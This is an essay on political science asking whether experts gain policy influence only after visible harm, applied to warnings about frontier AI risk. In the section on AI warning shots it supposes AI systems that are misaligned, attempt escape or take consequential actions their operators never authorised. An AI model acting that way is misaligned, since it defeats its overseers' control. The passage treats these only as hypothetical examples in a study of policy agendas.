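# Do AI experts gain influence over policy only after visible harm?

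## The claim that influence follows visible harm

Scientists, physicians and economists testify to legislatures, advise ministers and sometimes hold legal powers of their own, but governments follow their advice unevenly. Political scientists have spent decades trying to work out when and why. One common answer is that officials ignore a warning until something goes visibly wrong. This particularly worries some people who study artificial intelligence, because they expect that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, could do so much harm that acting only afterwards would be too late. The essay *Warning shots*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site popular with people concerned about such risks), makes the general claim that without a warning shot, "humans tend not to act".

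### The argument and its three versions

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Officials can attend seriously to only a few problems at a time. Political scientists call this short list the agenda.
2. A risk that has done no visible harm usually loses its place on the agenda to problems that are already hurting someone.
3. A sudden, visible event puts its subject on the agenda.
4. Experts on a subject get a hearing only while that subject is on the agenda.
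5. Experts on catastrophic AI risk must therefore wait for an event, which may come too late or never.

Few people would dispute the first step. The weakest point in the list is the word "only" in the fourth. Governments employ specialists, and a statute can let them decide matters that no minister is thinking about. The political scientist Peter Haas traced officials' demand for expert advice to uncertainty, and a disaster is only one source of uncertainty. The conclusion also assumes, though the list doesn't state it, that there will be no smaller warning of the danger from AI, or that any warning will come too close to the catastrophe to be useful.

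The claim can mean three different things. In the harm version, experts gain influence only after something has done damage. In the event version, a visible event must come first, but it need not hurt anyone. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957, for example, killed nobody but still alarmed Washington. The odds version, which is much weaker, holds that events make officials more likely to listen, but that experts sometimes succeed without them.

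Different evidence would refute each version. A single well-documented case in which specialists won a law or a power before anyone came to harm would refute the harm version. It would not refute the event version if a discovery or a harmless accident had come first; only influence that built up with no event at all would do that. The odds version is a claim about rates, so no single case can settle it, and testing it means comparing how often experts get their way after events and in quiet years. If the harm version is right, experts on catastrophic risk can do little except prepare, whereas if the event version is right, they might gain influence through a public demonstration or after a near miss (an event that could have done serious harm but did little or none).

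### Kingdon's three streams

The standard account of how problems reach the agenda comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, who built it in 1984 from interviews with people working on health and transport policy in Washington. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces it to the "garbage can" model of organisations that Cohen, March and Olsen published in 1972, in which problems, solutions and decision makers drift separately and meet partly by chance. The model even includes "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer".

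Kingdon sorted this disorder into three streams. The problem stream holds the conditions competing for officials' attention. The policy stream holds proposals, which specialists inside and outside government draft and revise, often for years before anyone asks for them. The politics stream holds the partisan make-up of government, pressure from interest groups and the national mood as elected officials perceive it. Each stream runs more or less on its own. Occasionally a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide for a short period, called a policy window, in which major change becomes possible. Somebody usually has to join the three streams, and Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, describe them as people who put considerable time and energy into connecting a solution they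 favour to a problem already in circulation. The same authors concede that many applications of the framework use its terms loosely, so a study that cites Kingdon may not use them as he did.

Problems get noticed in the first stream through indicators, feedback and focusing events. Indicators are statistics that track a condition, such as a crime rate, and feedback is what officials learn from running existing programmes. Kingdon thought that these two are often not enough, and that problems "need a little push", which a focusing event can supply.

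### Birkland's definition of a focusing event

Kingdon used "focusing event" for three things at once: a crisis or disaster, a symbol that suddenly catches on, and the personal experience of a policymaker. Thomas Birkland, who has studied the politics of disasters since the 1990s, cut this down to something researchers could measure. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, a paper that Birkland co-wrote, quote his definition of 1997. An event qualifies if it meets all of these conditions:

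- it is sudden;
- it is relatively rare;
- people can reasonably call it harmful, or say that it reveals the possibility of future harm;
- the actual or potential harm falls, or could fall, on a definable area or community of interest;
- policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time.

The third condition matters most for the argument about experts because events that hurt nobody can meet it. The last condition matters politically because officials who learn of a problem before the public can manage it quietly or bury it, but they have to answer for it at once if everyone learns together. DeLeo and colleagues conclude that even a disaster as large as COVID-19 did not meet the classic definition, because experts had expected a pandemic, the disease spread over weeks and months, and it was not confined to one place. It still had a profound effect on the agendas of Congress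 and the press.

Birkland also added the word "potential" to the term "focusing event". Nobody can tell on the day how much attention an event will draw, and a researcher who selects focusing events by the laws that followed them will necessarily find that laws follow focusing events. In a conference draft, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) goes further and calls his earlier theory "rather mechanistic". An event may break a deadlock or speed up a trend, he writes, but there is no guarantee it will change anything.

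### Four signs of expert influence

A subject can get attention without its experts gaining influence. Their influence shows in four places, and an observer can count something in each.

| Sign of influence | Observable measure |
|---|---|
| Attention to the experts' subject | Entries in the legislature's official record and stories in a leading newspaper, per quarter |
| Access to officials | Invitations to testify, seats on advisory bodies, appointments to government posts |
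| Adoption of proposals | Clauses in a law or rule that match what experts had already proposed |
| Delegated powers | Legal authority to approve, refuse or inspect, with the staff and money to use it |

The first measure is the best documented. DeLeo and colleagues counted mentions of infectious diseases in the *Congressional Record* and the *New York Times* from 1995 to 2020. The third is the easiest to misread, because officials may have wanted a clause for their own reasons even if it matches an expert's proposal. The signs also don't always appear together. A government can hold a year of hearings with every prominent scientist in the field and adopt nothing. It can also give a regulator new powers that the regulator's scientists never requested.

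### Thalidomide and the drug law of 1962

The American drug law of 1962 is a textbook case of reform after disaster, and it shows how much has to be in place beforehand. It began in 1959, when Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee, who chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, opened hearings on the cost of medicines. The hearings produced many indicators for the problem stream. *The price of pills* (Wilkening, 2019) reports that one firm charged patients 14 cents for a diabetes tablet that cost one cent to make, and that most manufacturers enjoyed margins above 70 percent. After 17 months and more than 10,000 pages of testimony, Kefauver introduced a bill, S.1552. Its boldest provision would have made companies license their patented drugs to competitors after three years, for a fixed fee of eight percent. The bill would also have let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which at the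 time judged new drugs for safety, judge whether they worked. Both proposals, which belong to the policy stream, were written before American newspaper readers had reason to fear thalidomide.

Political conditions were unfavourable to Kefauver's drug bill. Drug manufacturers presented it as an attack on free enterprise at the height of the Cold War and advertised in *Reader's Digest* and *The Saturday Evening Post*. The American Medical Association, which drew much of its income from drug advertising, argued that only practising physicians could decide whether a drug was effective. The *New England Journal of Medicine* supported most of the bill but not its patent provisions, so medical experts were divided. Kefauver refused to drop any provision, the Kennedy administration, after its narrow victory in 1960, would not use its political capital to support him, and the bill stalled.

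Meanwhile, an expert was already using existing powers. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on the market in dozens of countries, under the name Kevadon. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and physician who had only recently joined the agency. She refused to approve it because the clinical evidence was thin and data on long-term toxicity were lacking. FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* relates that she kept refusing despite intense pressure from the firm on her and her superiors. Her role does not fit neatly into one stream, because she was applying existing policy and her refusal later became feedback in the debate. It showed Congress that the old law had kept the drug off the market, but that much had depended on one careful reviewer. Even so, Merrell had given the drug to nearly 20,000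 Americans as an investigational product.

The disaster, which belongs to the problem stream, unfolded slowly. The German pediatrician Widukind Lenz reported his suspicion to the drug's maker on 15 November 1961 and announced it at a medical meeting five days later. By March 1962 many countries had banned thalidomide, which caused birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide. Kefauver learned of this through Helen Taussig, a cardiologist at Johns Hopkins University. In July 1962, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, he alerted the press to revive his stalled bill. Thalidomide therefore doesn't fit Birkland's last condition well. Specialists and some officials had known for months, and the American public found out suddenly because Kefauver went to the press. Part of the effect that people usually credit to the disaster came from the actions of a policy entrepreneur.

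Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments on 10 October 1962, about three months later. By then the White House supported the bill, and the problem it addressed had shifted from price to safety. The bill no longer included compulsory licences or price controls. *Orphans in the Market* (Mikami 2017) describes a significantly revised bill that stressed safety and efficacy. Firms now had to show by adequate and well-controlled investigations that a drug worked, and the FDA had to approve each application affirmatively, whereas previously an application took effect by default if the agency did not intervene. Thalidomide was an effective sedative that proved unsafe, so the efficacy requirement, the law's best-known novelty, addressed a fault the drug did not have. The requirement had already been proposed, and a roughly related problem gave it the chance to pass.

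On the four signs, experts gained a good deal. Press attention to the FDA was intermittent before 1962 and became more frequent from the middle of the decade. Kelsey received a presidential award at the White House, and Kennedy handed her one of the pens from the signing. The new law adopted the standard of proof used by people who run clinical trials, rather than the American Medical Association's preferred test, the accumulated experience of physicians. The delegated powers were the most lasting gain. From 1966 the National Academy of Sciences ran thirty panels of six experts each to review drugs approved since 1938, and the FDA eventually found about a third of those drugs ineffective. Reformers got nothing on prices, the issue that had started the effort. The gains also had critics. Annual approvals of new single drugs fell from an average of 46.2 before the law to 15.7 in the following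 decade, and *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* treats the amendments as an example of "crisis-driven regulatory panic".

The disaster achieved within months what years of hearings had not, which looks like strong support for the harm version. But Kelsey used real power in 1960, before Lenz had published anything. A defender of the harm version can reply that her power came from the 1938 drug law, which Congress had passed only after a toxic medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 Americans. That reply is fair, but it changes the claim, because harm would be needed only once, to create the office, and not again for the experts who later hold it. Most of the harm in 1962 also happened abroad. The FDA identified 17 American cases, and much of what frightened the American public was the harm Kelsey had prevented.

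### What AI writers mean by a warning shot

Writers on AI risk came to a similar idea in a different way. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of research on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that no event would make it common knowledge that the time to act had come. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites the researcher Paul Christiano, writing in 2019, for the more hopeful expectation that a limited disaster would bring about global cooperation, though the paper itself doubts that such an event would change the race between AI developers. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith devoted a section of *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) to warning shots. He preferred that they come early, when people can still control the systems involved and have time to learn from them, and he warned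 that the attention they bring may not be enough if the technical problem is hard.

Writers use "warning shot" to mean different things. The topic page on the EA Forum defines it as a global catastrophe that indirectly reduces existential risk by raising concern about future catastrophes. A commenter on another post there, *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, argues that nothing bad happens in a warning shot, and that people would call it a disaster if something did. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* uses the term for a limited disaster, a "Chernobyl moment". *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, uses it for both an AI emergency and controlled scenarios that researchers might set up. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists several related terms and notes that people use them inconsistently.

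Part of the disagreement is about scale. The military metaphor implies a shot that misses, but people who study human extinction can still count an accident that kills millions as a warning. The larger disagreement is about whether the definition should include the audience's reaction. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* focuses mainly on the event itself, in which the AI must show impressive abilities and be clearly misaligned, meaning that it pursues ends its makers did not intend. For a warning shot to be effective, *Warning shots for AI existential risk* requires that the event surprise people, that they blame AI for it, and that it turn them against further development. Whether AI was really responsible is not critical, so a power cut wrongly blamed on an AI system might qualify. A real escape attempt would not qualify if the public dismissed it.

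If the definition of a warning shot includes the reaction to it, the claim about experts is true by definition, because an event that moved nobody would not count. The commenter made this complaint in calling the term "a conclusion, not a fact". Birkland uses the word "potential" to deal with the same problem for focusing events, and the event can be separated from the reaction here too. A warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that points to a much larger danger of the same kind, whether or not anyone heeds it. A loss-of-control incident, in which an AI system takes consequential actions that its operators neither authorised nor stopped in time, can be a warning shot on the day it happens, even if no official ever hears of it.

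## How an event moves an issue onto the agenda

After thalidomide, officials paid far more attention to whether drug firms should have to prove that their products worked, although the case for requiring it was no stronger than before. Research on government budgets suggests that long neglect followed by a sudden jump in attention is the normal pattern.

### Why officials pass over most warnings

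Officials rarely lack information, but their attention is limited. Jones and Baumgartner (2005) point out in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy* that interest groups, think tanks and agencies in Washington all have reasons to supply information, because if they stay silent, officials hear only from their competitors. An expert's report on a new danger therefore competes for that attention with many reports on other subjects, of varying reliability.

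The political scientists Jones and Baumgartner compare real officials with an ideal decision maker, who follows many indicators of a problem, weights each by its relevance and reliability, and adjusts policy in proportion to the total. Real officials tend to fix on one or two indicators and neglect the rest until they can no longer do so. American policymakers, for example, had plenty of information about problems in the treatment of prisoners in Iraq but treated the matter as irrelevant until the photographs from Abu Ghraib appeared. Jones and Baumgartner call this disproportionate information processing. Officials underreact for a long time, their errors accumulate, and then they overcorrect.

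Institutions lengthen the delay. A new law needs the agreement of many people who can each hold it up, and Jones and Baumgartner treat the difficulty of getting that agreement as a kind of friction. Without friction, the government's response would be proportional to the signal. If friction were fixed, weak signals would get no response, and stronger ones would get a proportional response minus a fixed amount. Jones and Baumgartner think friction varies with pressure, because people who resist a proposal while pressure is weak may support it once pressure is strong. In one simulation they represent this by cubing the signal, so a signal of 0.5 gets a response of 0.125 and a signal of 2 gets a response of 8. The second signal is four times as strong but gets 64 times the response. They acknowledge that the cube is arbitrary. Other curves that start flat and then rise steeply would produce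 a similar pattern.

### The evidence from budgets

If officials adjusted policy in proportion to many separate signals, yearly policy changes would form a bell curve, because the sum of many independent influences tends towards that shape. Jones and Baumgartner tested this on the US federal budget by pooling the annual percentage changes, after inflation, in its spending categories from 1947 to 2003. The distribution is fat-tailed, with many more tiny changes, many more very large ones, and fewer moderate ones than a bell curve. The typical category grew by about four percent a year, but a few categories more than doubled in a single year.

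Jones and Baumgartner then simulated a government with friction over a million periods. Each period brought a random signal drawn from a bell curve. The simulated government responded fully to signals above a threshold and partially to weaker ones. The unanswered part carried over to the next period, where it could build up or be offset by a signal in the opposite direction. Kurtosis, a measure of how fat a distribution's tails are, is 3 for a bell curve. With high friction, the simulated responses had a kurtosis of about 371. Real budget changes were even more extreme, which they attribute to factors they left out, notably self-reinforcing surges of attention.

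According to Weible, a scholar of the policy process, other researchers have found the same pattern in the budgets of about two dozen other countries, including China and Brazil, and in American lawmaking, court decisions and executive orders. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009) compared the United States, Belgium and Denmark and found that friction increases at later stages of the policy process. An event should therefore get a subject discussed more easily than it gets a law passed.

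Fat tails don't prove that officials process information badly. A war affects many programmes at once, so the signals reaching a government may not add up to a bell curve. Pooling calm programmes with volatile ones can also produce fat tails, even if each programme follows a bell curve. Jones and Baumgartner accept that a particular event can explain a particular jump, but they argue that events alone can't explain the overall pattern, which depends on how governments respond. If they are right, the same event could have a large effect or none, depending on how much pressure had built up before it.

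### A threshold model with illustrative numbers

A small model shows how this could work. Suppose that the pressure on officials to act on a subject starts at zero and loses a fifth of its value every month, as people forget and other subjects intrude. Each new warning adds to it. In symbols,

P(t) = 0.8 × P(t − 1) + w(t),

where P(t) is the pressure in month t and w(t) is the weight of that month's warning. Officials act only when the pressure reaches 10. An expert report has a weight of 1 and a visible event has a weight of 8. All of these numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured their real equivalents. The steady decay is also an assumption, and Jones and Baumgartner's simulation has no equivalent of it.

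| Illustrative case | Pressure | Do officials act? |
|---|---|---|
| After five monthly reports | 3.4 | No |
| After ten monthly reports | 4.5 | No |
| Monthly reports without end | Approaches 5.0 | No |
| Event one month after the tenth report | 11.6 | Yes |
| Event four months after the tenth report | 9.8 | No |
| Event with no earlier reports | 8.0 | No |

Ten reports raise the pressure to only 4.5 because the early ones have mostly faded by the time the last arrives. More reports at this pace could never raise it above 5, where the monthly loss of a fifth cancels the gain from a new report. When the event comes, the pressure jumps to 11.6.

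In the model, the event alone would not have reached the threshold. The reports made up the difference, but only because they were recent. Four months after the last report, the same event just misses the threshold. An observer who compared the months before and after the event would wrongly conclude that the reports had been useless and the event decisive.

Reports could also reach the threshold without any event. Ten would be enough if pressure did not decay, or if all ten arrived in the same month and officials counted them separately. With decay, a steady flow of more than two a month would eventually be enough. The harm and event versions of the claim therefore hold only for some settings of the model, and the odds version describes the model better. The model doesn't explain why an event should weigh eight times as much as a report.

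### Availability cascades

An event moves an issue onto the agenda partly by setting off further signals. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described this process in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). They begin with the availability heuristic, a finding from psychology that people judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. A vivid accident is easy to recall, so people who hear of it think the danger is more likely and talk about it. This makes the accident easier for others to recall, and they talk about it in turn.

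Two social pressures strengthen the loop. People who know little about a risk take other people's alarm as evidence that it is real, and people who have doubts keep quiet because they don't want to seem callous or foolish. Kuran and Sunstein also describe "availability entrepreneurs", activists who understand the process and try to start or steer it. Kefauver's call to the press about thalidomide is a good example of this.

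One of Kuran and Sunstein's main examples is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built on and around an old chemical dump. Alarm about the site spread across the country in the late 1970s and helped produce the Superfund law of 1980, which pays for cleaning up toxic waste. Kuran and Sunstein argue that the alarm went well beyond what the scientific evidence supported. They wanted civil servants to be better insulated from surges of public demand, and the public to have easier access to scientific information. In their view, cascades of public alarm can take influence away from experts, since an event may put a subject on the agenda while officials listen mainly to frightened constituents.

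Some quantitative evidence suggests that attention to an issue attracts more attention. In *Why are policy agendas punctuated*, Walgrave and Vliegenthart studied media coverage and the questions that members of the Belgian parliament put to ministers in the 1990s. They found that friction and cascading each contributed independently to bursts of attention. The cascades they studied were surges of attention among politicians and journalists, so the result supports Kuran and Sunstein's general idea but doesn't test the psychology behind it.

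### Birkland's comparison of four kinds of disaster

Cascades don't follow every accident. To find out where events gain attention, Birkland, in *After Disaster*, compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. His lecture slides on the book, which MIT OpenCourseWare publishes, list what he expected to determine how much attention a disaster gets:

- the amount of media coverage;
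- the damage and deaths;
- the scope of the disaster;
- the mobilisation of people and groups who speak about it;
- the tone of what they say about existing policy.

He also examined testimony at congressional hearings, recording what witnesses talked about and whether they were discussing a specific event.

This "political model" fitted earthquakes better than hurricanes. At hearings about a particular earthquake, witnesses talked mostly about disaster relief. When they were not discussing a particular earthquake, they talked mostly about the National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Program, a federal programme of research and safety measures that dates from 1977. Witnesses on hurricanes talked mostly about relief in both situations. Birkland attributes this to there being more "politics" in earthquakes. Seismologists and engineers had their own policy to defend and extend, while hurricanes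 had no comparable group of advocates. The earthquake specialists also had access to Congress in quiet periods, which counts against the stronger versions of the claim, although a defender could reply that earlier earthquakes had helped to create their programme.

When the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, public outrage at the highly visible damage ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. The 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had less concrete results. Its effects were intangible, and the two sides in the argument over nuclear power were already entrenched. Opponents could cite the accident as proof of the danger, and supporters could reply that the containment building had held.

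Interest groups therefore help to determine how much an event affects the agenda. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most focusing events changed the dominant issues in their field, and that groups often worked either to spread the issue or to contain it. But the evidence comes from one country, each category contains only a few very large events, and the model worked less well for hurricanes. According to *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, few researchers have tried to understand how such events work, so the argument still relies heavily on Birkland's comparison.

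### How attention fades

Attention also fades, sometimes before officials have done much. The economist Anthony Downs gave the best-known account of this in 1972, in an essay called *Up and Down with Ecology*. He called the pattern the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages:

1. The problem exists and may alarm experts, but the public pays little attention.
2. A dramatic event or series of events alarms the public, which is confident that society can solve the problem.
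3. People realise how much a solution would cost, and that some of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged, frightened or bored, and another issue usually takes over.
5. The problem enters a long period of low attention, with occasional revivals.

Downs expected the cycle only for problems that most people don't suffer from directly, whose causes benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and that soon stop being exciting. He also noted that institutions set up during the second stage tend to survive the later ones. The FDA's powers over new drugs, for instance, long outlasted the public's interest in Elixir Sulfanilamide.

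New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina appears to have followed this course. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) cites surveys of its residents. In late 2006, 30 percent put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent named hurricane protection as their top concern. The first survey counted the top two answers and the second only the first, so the real fall was probably smaller than these figures imply. Hurricane Betsy in 1965 had prompted a federal project to strengthen the city's defences, but the completion date slipped from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008, and the work was unfinished when Katrina struck in 2005.

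The threshold model behaves in a similar way. The event raises the pressure to 11.6. If monthly reports then resume, the pressure falls to 10.3 after one month and 9.2 after two. The period in which officials will act lasts two months if the reports resume and one month if they stop.

### Relief, preparedness and votes

Some of the delay may come from voters. Healy and Malhotra studied presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in more than 3,000 American counties. They combined election results with records of disaster damage and federal spending, split into relief (mainly payments after a disaster) and preparedness (such as flood control and earthquake planning). They compared each county with itself over time and removed nationwide swings, so permanent differences between counties could not produce the result.

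Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county increased the vote share of the president's party there by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one additional vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. The government's budget was consistent with those incentives, averaging $3.05 billion a year for relief and $195 million for preparedness from 1985 to 2004.

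Preparedness was nevertheless a good investment. A one percent increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105 percent. Damage averaged $47.0 billion a cycle, so an increase of about $6.7 million saved about $49.4 million, or $7.37 per dollar, within a single cycle. Healy and Malhotra put the total saving at about $15 per dollar, assuming four percent annual interest and protective works that lose six percent of their value each year. This is an average, and they warn that the next dollar would probably save less if the government had already paid for the most urgent projects. The $15 estimate is also at the top of the $4 to $15 range in *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a summary by the 2035 Initiative, which works on climate policy.

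Healy and Malhotra tried to find out why voters responded to disaster relief but ignored spending on preparedness. Voters responded only to relief that went directly to individuals, not to relief for public purposes such as clearing debris. Impatience did not seem to be the explanation, because spending in the final year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years. Voters also ignored preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so the reason was not simply that a later president got the credit. Healy and Malhotra could not test whether voters had heard of the projects.

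That gap matters because later research disputes their picture of the voter. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69 percent wanted the government to put prevention before relief, and 20 percent wanted the reverse. Prevention kept its lead after respondents read opposing arguments, and most Republicans and most people with little trust in government also preferred it. Respondents favoured hypothetical candidates who had spent more on prevention. The study also found that ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other measures, so the support was not confined to surveys.

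The two sets of findings are compatible if voters like prevention but rarely notice it. Survey respondents learn that a candidate spent money on prevention, whereas real voters may never find out. News coverage follows disasters, and relief payments have an obvious source. Officials may also misread the public. Gilens and colleagues cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention.

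Politicians have little electoral incentive to act on an expert's warning, even a convincing one. On Healy and Malhotra's averages, $27 million in disaster relief would win about 1,000 votes. The same sum spent on preparedness would prevent roughly $200 million of damage within one election cycle but win no votes that they could detect. When a precaution works, voters don't see the disaster it prevented. Ignoring the warning can therefore be rational for a politician who wants to be re-elected, and another report with better evidence may not help.

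An event makes a danger visible, even to people it did not harm. In January 2005, experts called the weak levees of California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb". Katrina struck the Gulf Coast that August. It did not flood California or change the experts' warning, but in 2006, 64 percent of California voters approved $4.1 billion in flood-control bonds. Supporters cited Katrina in their ballot argument. Two thirds of voters in Los Angeles County voted in favour, although most of the spending would not benefit the county directly.

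Politicians can sometimes make precautions visible without a disaster. In the late 1990s the federal government's Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million for local preparedness work that involved businesses and community leaders. Between 1996 and 2000 the Democratic vote held up 1.9 points better in their counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this result only suggestive, because the chosen communities may have differed in other ways.

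These figures are all for recurring hazards. Economists can use decades of damage records to estimate how much a dollar of protection against floods or hurricanes saves. An expert who warns of something unprecedented has no such records, and a politician who doubts the warning can also dismiss any estimate of what prevention would save.

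## Why officials turn to experts after an event

After an event, many people offer to explain the problem to officials, and the specialists who warned of the danger are only one group among them. Officials may prefer a trusted civil servant, the company that caused the trouble or a professor who had never written on the subject. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, gave the standard account of why officials turn to specialists at all.

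### Haas's theory of expert influence

Haas's explanation rests on officials' uncertainty about causes. A minister who hears that industrial gases may be destroying the ozone layer doesn't know what causes what, whereas in a budget dispute she knows how such disputes work even if she can't predict who will win. She therefore can't work out where her country's interest lies, and needs someone to describe the process and the likely results of each response. But officials often fail to notice how little they understand, and Haas thought it often takes "a crisis or shock" to break their habits and send them looking for help.

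After a shock, leaders also find it harder to tell who their allies are and which position will keep them in office, and standard procedures may stop working. Political calculation and routine therefore compete less with expert advice.

Haas called the specialists who can use this opening an epistemic community, a group of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence and a policy aim. In whaling politics, for example, the special issue separates the scientists who studied whales from the industry's managers and from the environmentalists who campaigned against it. Haas expected an epistemic community, unlike an interest group, to withdraw from the debate if new evidence undermined its beliefs about causes. Some members take government posts, and their influence can then outlast the crisis.

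The theory doesn't require anyone to be harmed. Haas noted that experts can create the shock themselves, with a finding or report that reaches officials and the public through the news. He later made a stronger claim, writing in a 2001 encyclopedia article that officials solicit and select new ideas "only after crises" (quoted in Cross, 2013, *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*).

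Cross, a political scientist, disagrees, arguing that uncertainty is the normal condition of international politics and so can't explain why experts succeed at one time and fail at another. Officials may be more likely to call on experts after a crisis, but not necessarily to follow their advice. One of her examples is cholera. Scientists disagreed for years about whether a microbe or foul vapours caused it, and governments first adopted international sanitary guidelines only after the scientists reached agreement in the late 1890s. Cholera had already killed a great many people, so the case is not evidence against the claim that experts gain influence only after visible harm, but it does suggest that the timing depended on the experts' agreement as well as on the deaths.

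Haas described two views of what officials want from advice. Organisation theorists expect officials to defer to anyone with credible technical knowledge, while students of politics expect leaders to defer only to advice that serves aims they already have. Officials may ask for statistics to justify waiting, for instance, and if a policy fails they can point to the experts who recommended it. Haas thought that experts brought in for such reasons sometimes push policy further than the officials intended.

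### Demand for advice in Poland and the Czech Republic

Most research on epistemic communities has examined cases in which they succeeded, which makes them look more powerful than they are. *Halted Diffusion* (Löblová 2016), a doctoral thesis, compared a success with a failure. Specialists in Poland and the Czech Republic wanted their governments to create an agency for health technology assessment, the evaluation of whether a drug or scanner is worth its cost. Poland created one in 2005, while the Czech government debated the idea between 2011 and 2013 without creating one.

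Löblová interviewed 66 people involved in health policy in the two countries and traced the specialists' influence through four steps: forming a group with shared beliefs, promoting their policy, gaining access to decision-makers, and persuading them. The Polish specialists completed all four. The health ministry had approved no innovative drugs for public funding for several years, and the European Commission was considering legal action over its procedures. A 2004 Constitutional Court ruling had also made it urgent to define which treatments patients were entitled to. The specialists presented an agency as the answer to both problems, and a health minister from a different government continued the plan.

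Czech hospitals had been free to buy scanners and other expensive equipment since 2007, when a court struck down the committee that controlled such purchases. The health minister, Leoš Heger, wanted the committee back, but one of his advisers persuaded him to consider an assessment agency instead. After the government fell, Svatopluk Němeček became minister in 2014. His advisers agreed that assessment was a good idea, but they chose a quicker remedy and set up a new advisory committee within three months. Several of the leading specialists lost access to the ministry, and their group stopped campaigning.

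Löblová concludes that experts' influence depends mainly on officials' demand for advice. Officials may want advice because they are uncertain, but also because they need help with an urgent problem, the legitimacy that comes from consulting experts, or support for a position they already hold. Demand can disappear for reasons outside the experts' control, as it did when the Czech government fell. Her evidence comes from two countries and a technical subject that few voters follow, so it may not apply to more contentious issues. Still, no disaster preceded the creation of the Polish agency, and a court ruling and a threat of legal action don't meet Birkland's definition of a focusing event. At least for modest reforms, the case therefore counts against the claim that experts gain influence only after visible harm, and also against the claim that they gain it only after a focusing event.

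### Conditions for success

In a later overview, Löblová (2018), in *Epistemic communities and experts in health policy-making*, gives four possible explanations when experts fail. One of the steps may have broken down, rivals may have been more persuasive, the conditions may have been wrong, or officials may not have wanted advice. She observes that experts usually respond to failure by trying to communicate better, which won't help if communication was not the problem. Her work and Cross's review of earlier studies suggest that experts are more likely to succeed when:

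- officials want advice, because they face a pressing problem, are unhappy with existing policy or need legitimacy;
- the experts can reach the people who decide, and keep that access when ministers change;
- the experts agree with one another, and their rivals are less united;
- they become involved early, while officials are still defining the problem;
- the subject is technical, with respected quantitative data;
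- their proposal is compatible with how existing institutions work;
- officials have no quicker or cheaper alternative.

Researchers drew many of these conditions from single cases, so nobody knows how much each one matters. Cross considers unity the most important. She expects a group to be more persuasive if its members went through demanding selection and training, meet often, and share professional norms and a common culture. Expertise alone doesn't produce such a group. *The Limits of Epistemic Communities* argues that two European Union bodies, the European Defence Agency and the EU Intelligence Analysis Centre, are not epistemic communities, although their members are high-level security experts. According to Haas, when the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions, officials tend to settle the matter on political grounds.

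Several critics doubt that experts have much influence on the largest questions. Cross cites Ronald Krebs, who accepts that epistemic communities may guide governments on the consequences of pollution or the details of using military force, but thinks leaders rarely rely on them to understand basic issues in international relations. Cross replies that many of these experts work inside government, where they have direct access. But direct access doesn't show that experts change leaders' minds on basic issues.

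### How officials choose among experts

These conditions describe a group's chances in general, but after an event officials must also choose quickly between groups. Four things seem to guide their choice.

Officials tend to turn to experts they already know. Cross suggests that experts may need to establish themselves before a crisis to have a legitimate voice during it. An official with a week to respond has little time to check strangers' credentials, even though one of them may have given the most accurate warning.

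Officials also need a proposal they can act on. Němeček's advisers faced a deadline, and a committee that could start work at once and settle the details of its methods later suited them better than a carefully designed agency. The Czech specialists may have been right that their design was sounder, but it took longer.

Whether advice fits what the government already wants also matters, as Germany's response to the March 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan illustrates. Chancellor Angela Merkel's government had extended the operating lives of Germany's reactors the previous autumn. Within days of the accident she ordered the oldest ones to shut down temporarily, and her government then consulted two bodies. The Reactor Safety Commission, made up of technical specialists, found that German plants were better protected than Fukushima against flooding and loss of power. An ethics commission that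 included church leaders, academics and former politicians recommended that Germany give up nuclear power within a decade, which matched the direction in which Merkel was already moving. Parliament voted that summer to close the last reactor by 2022.

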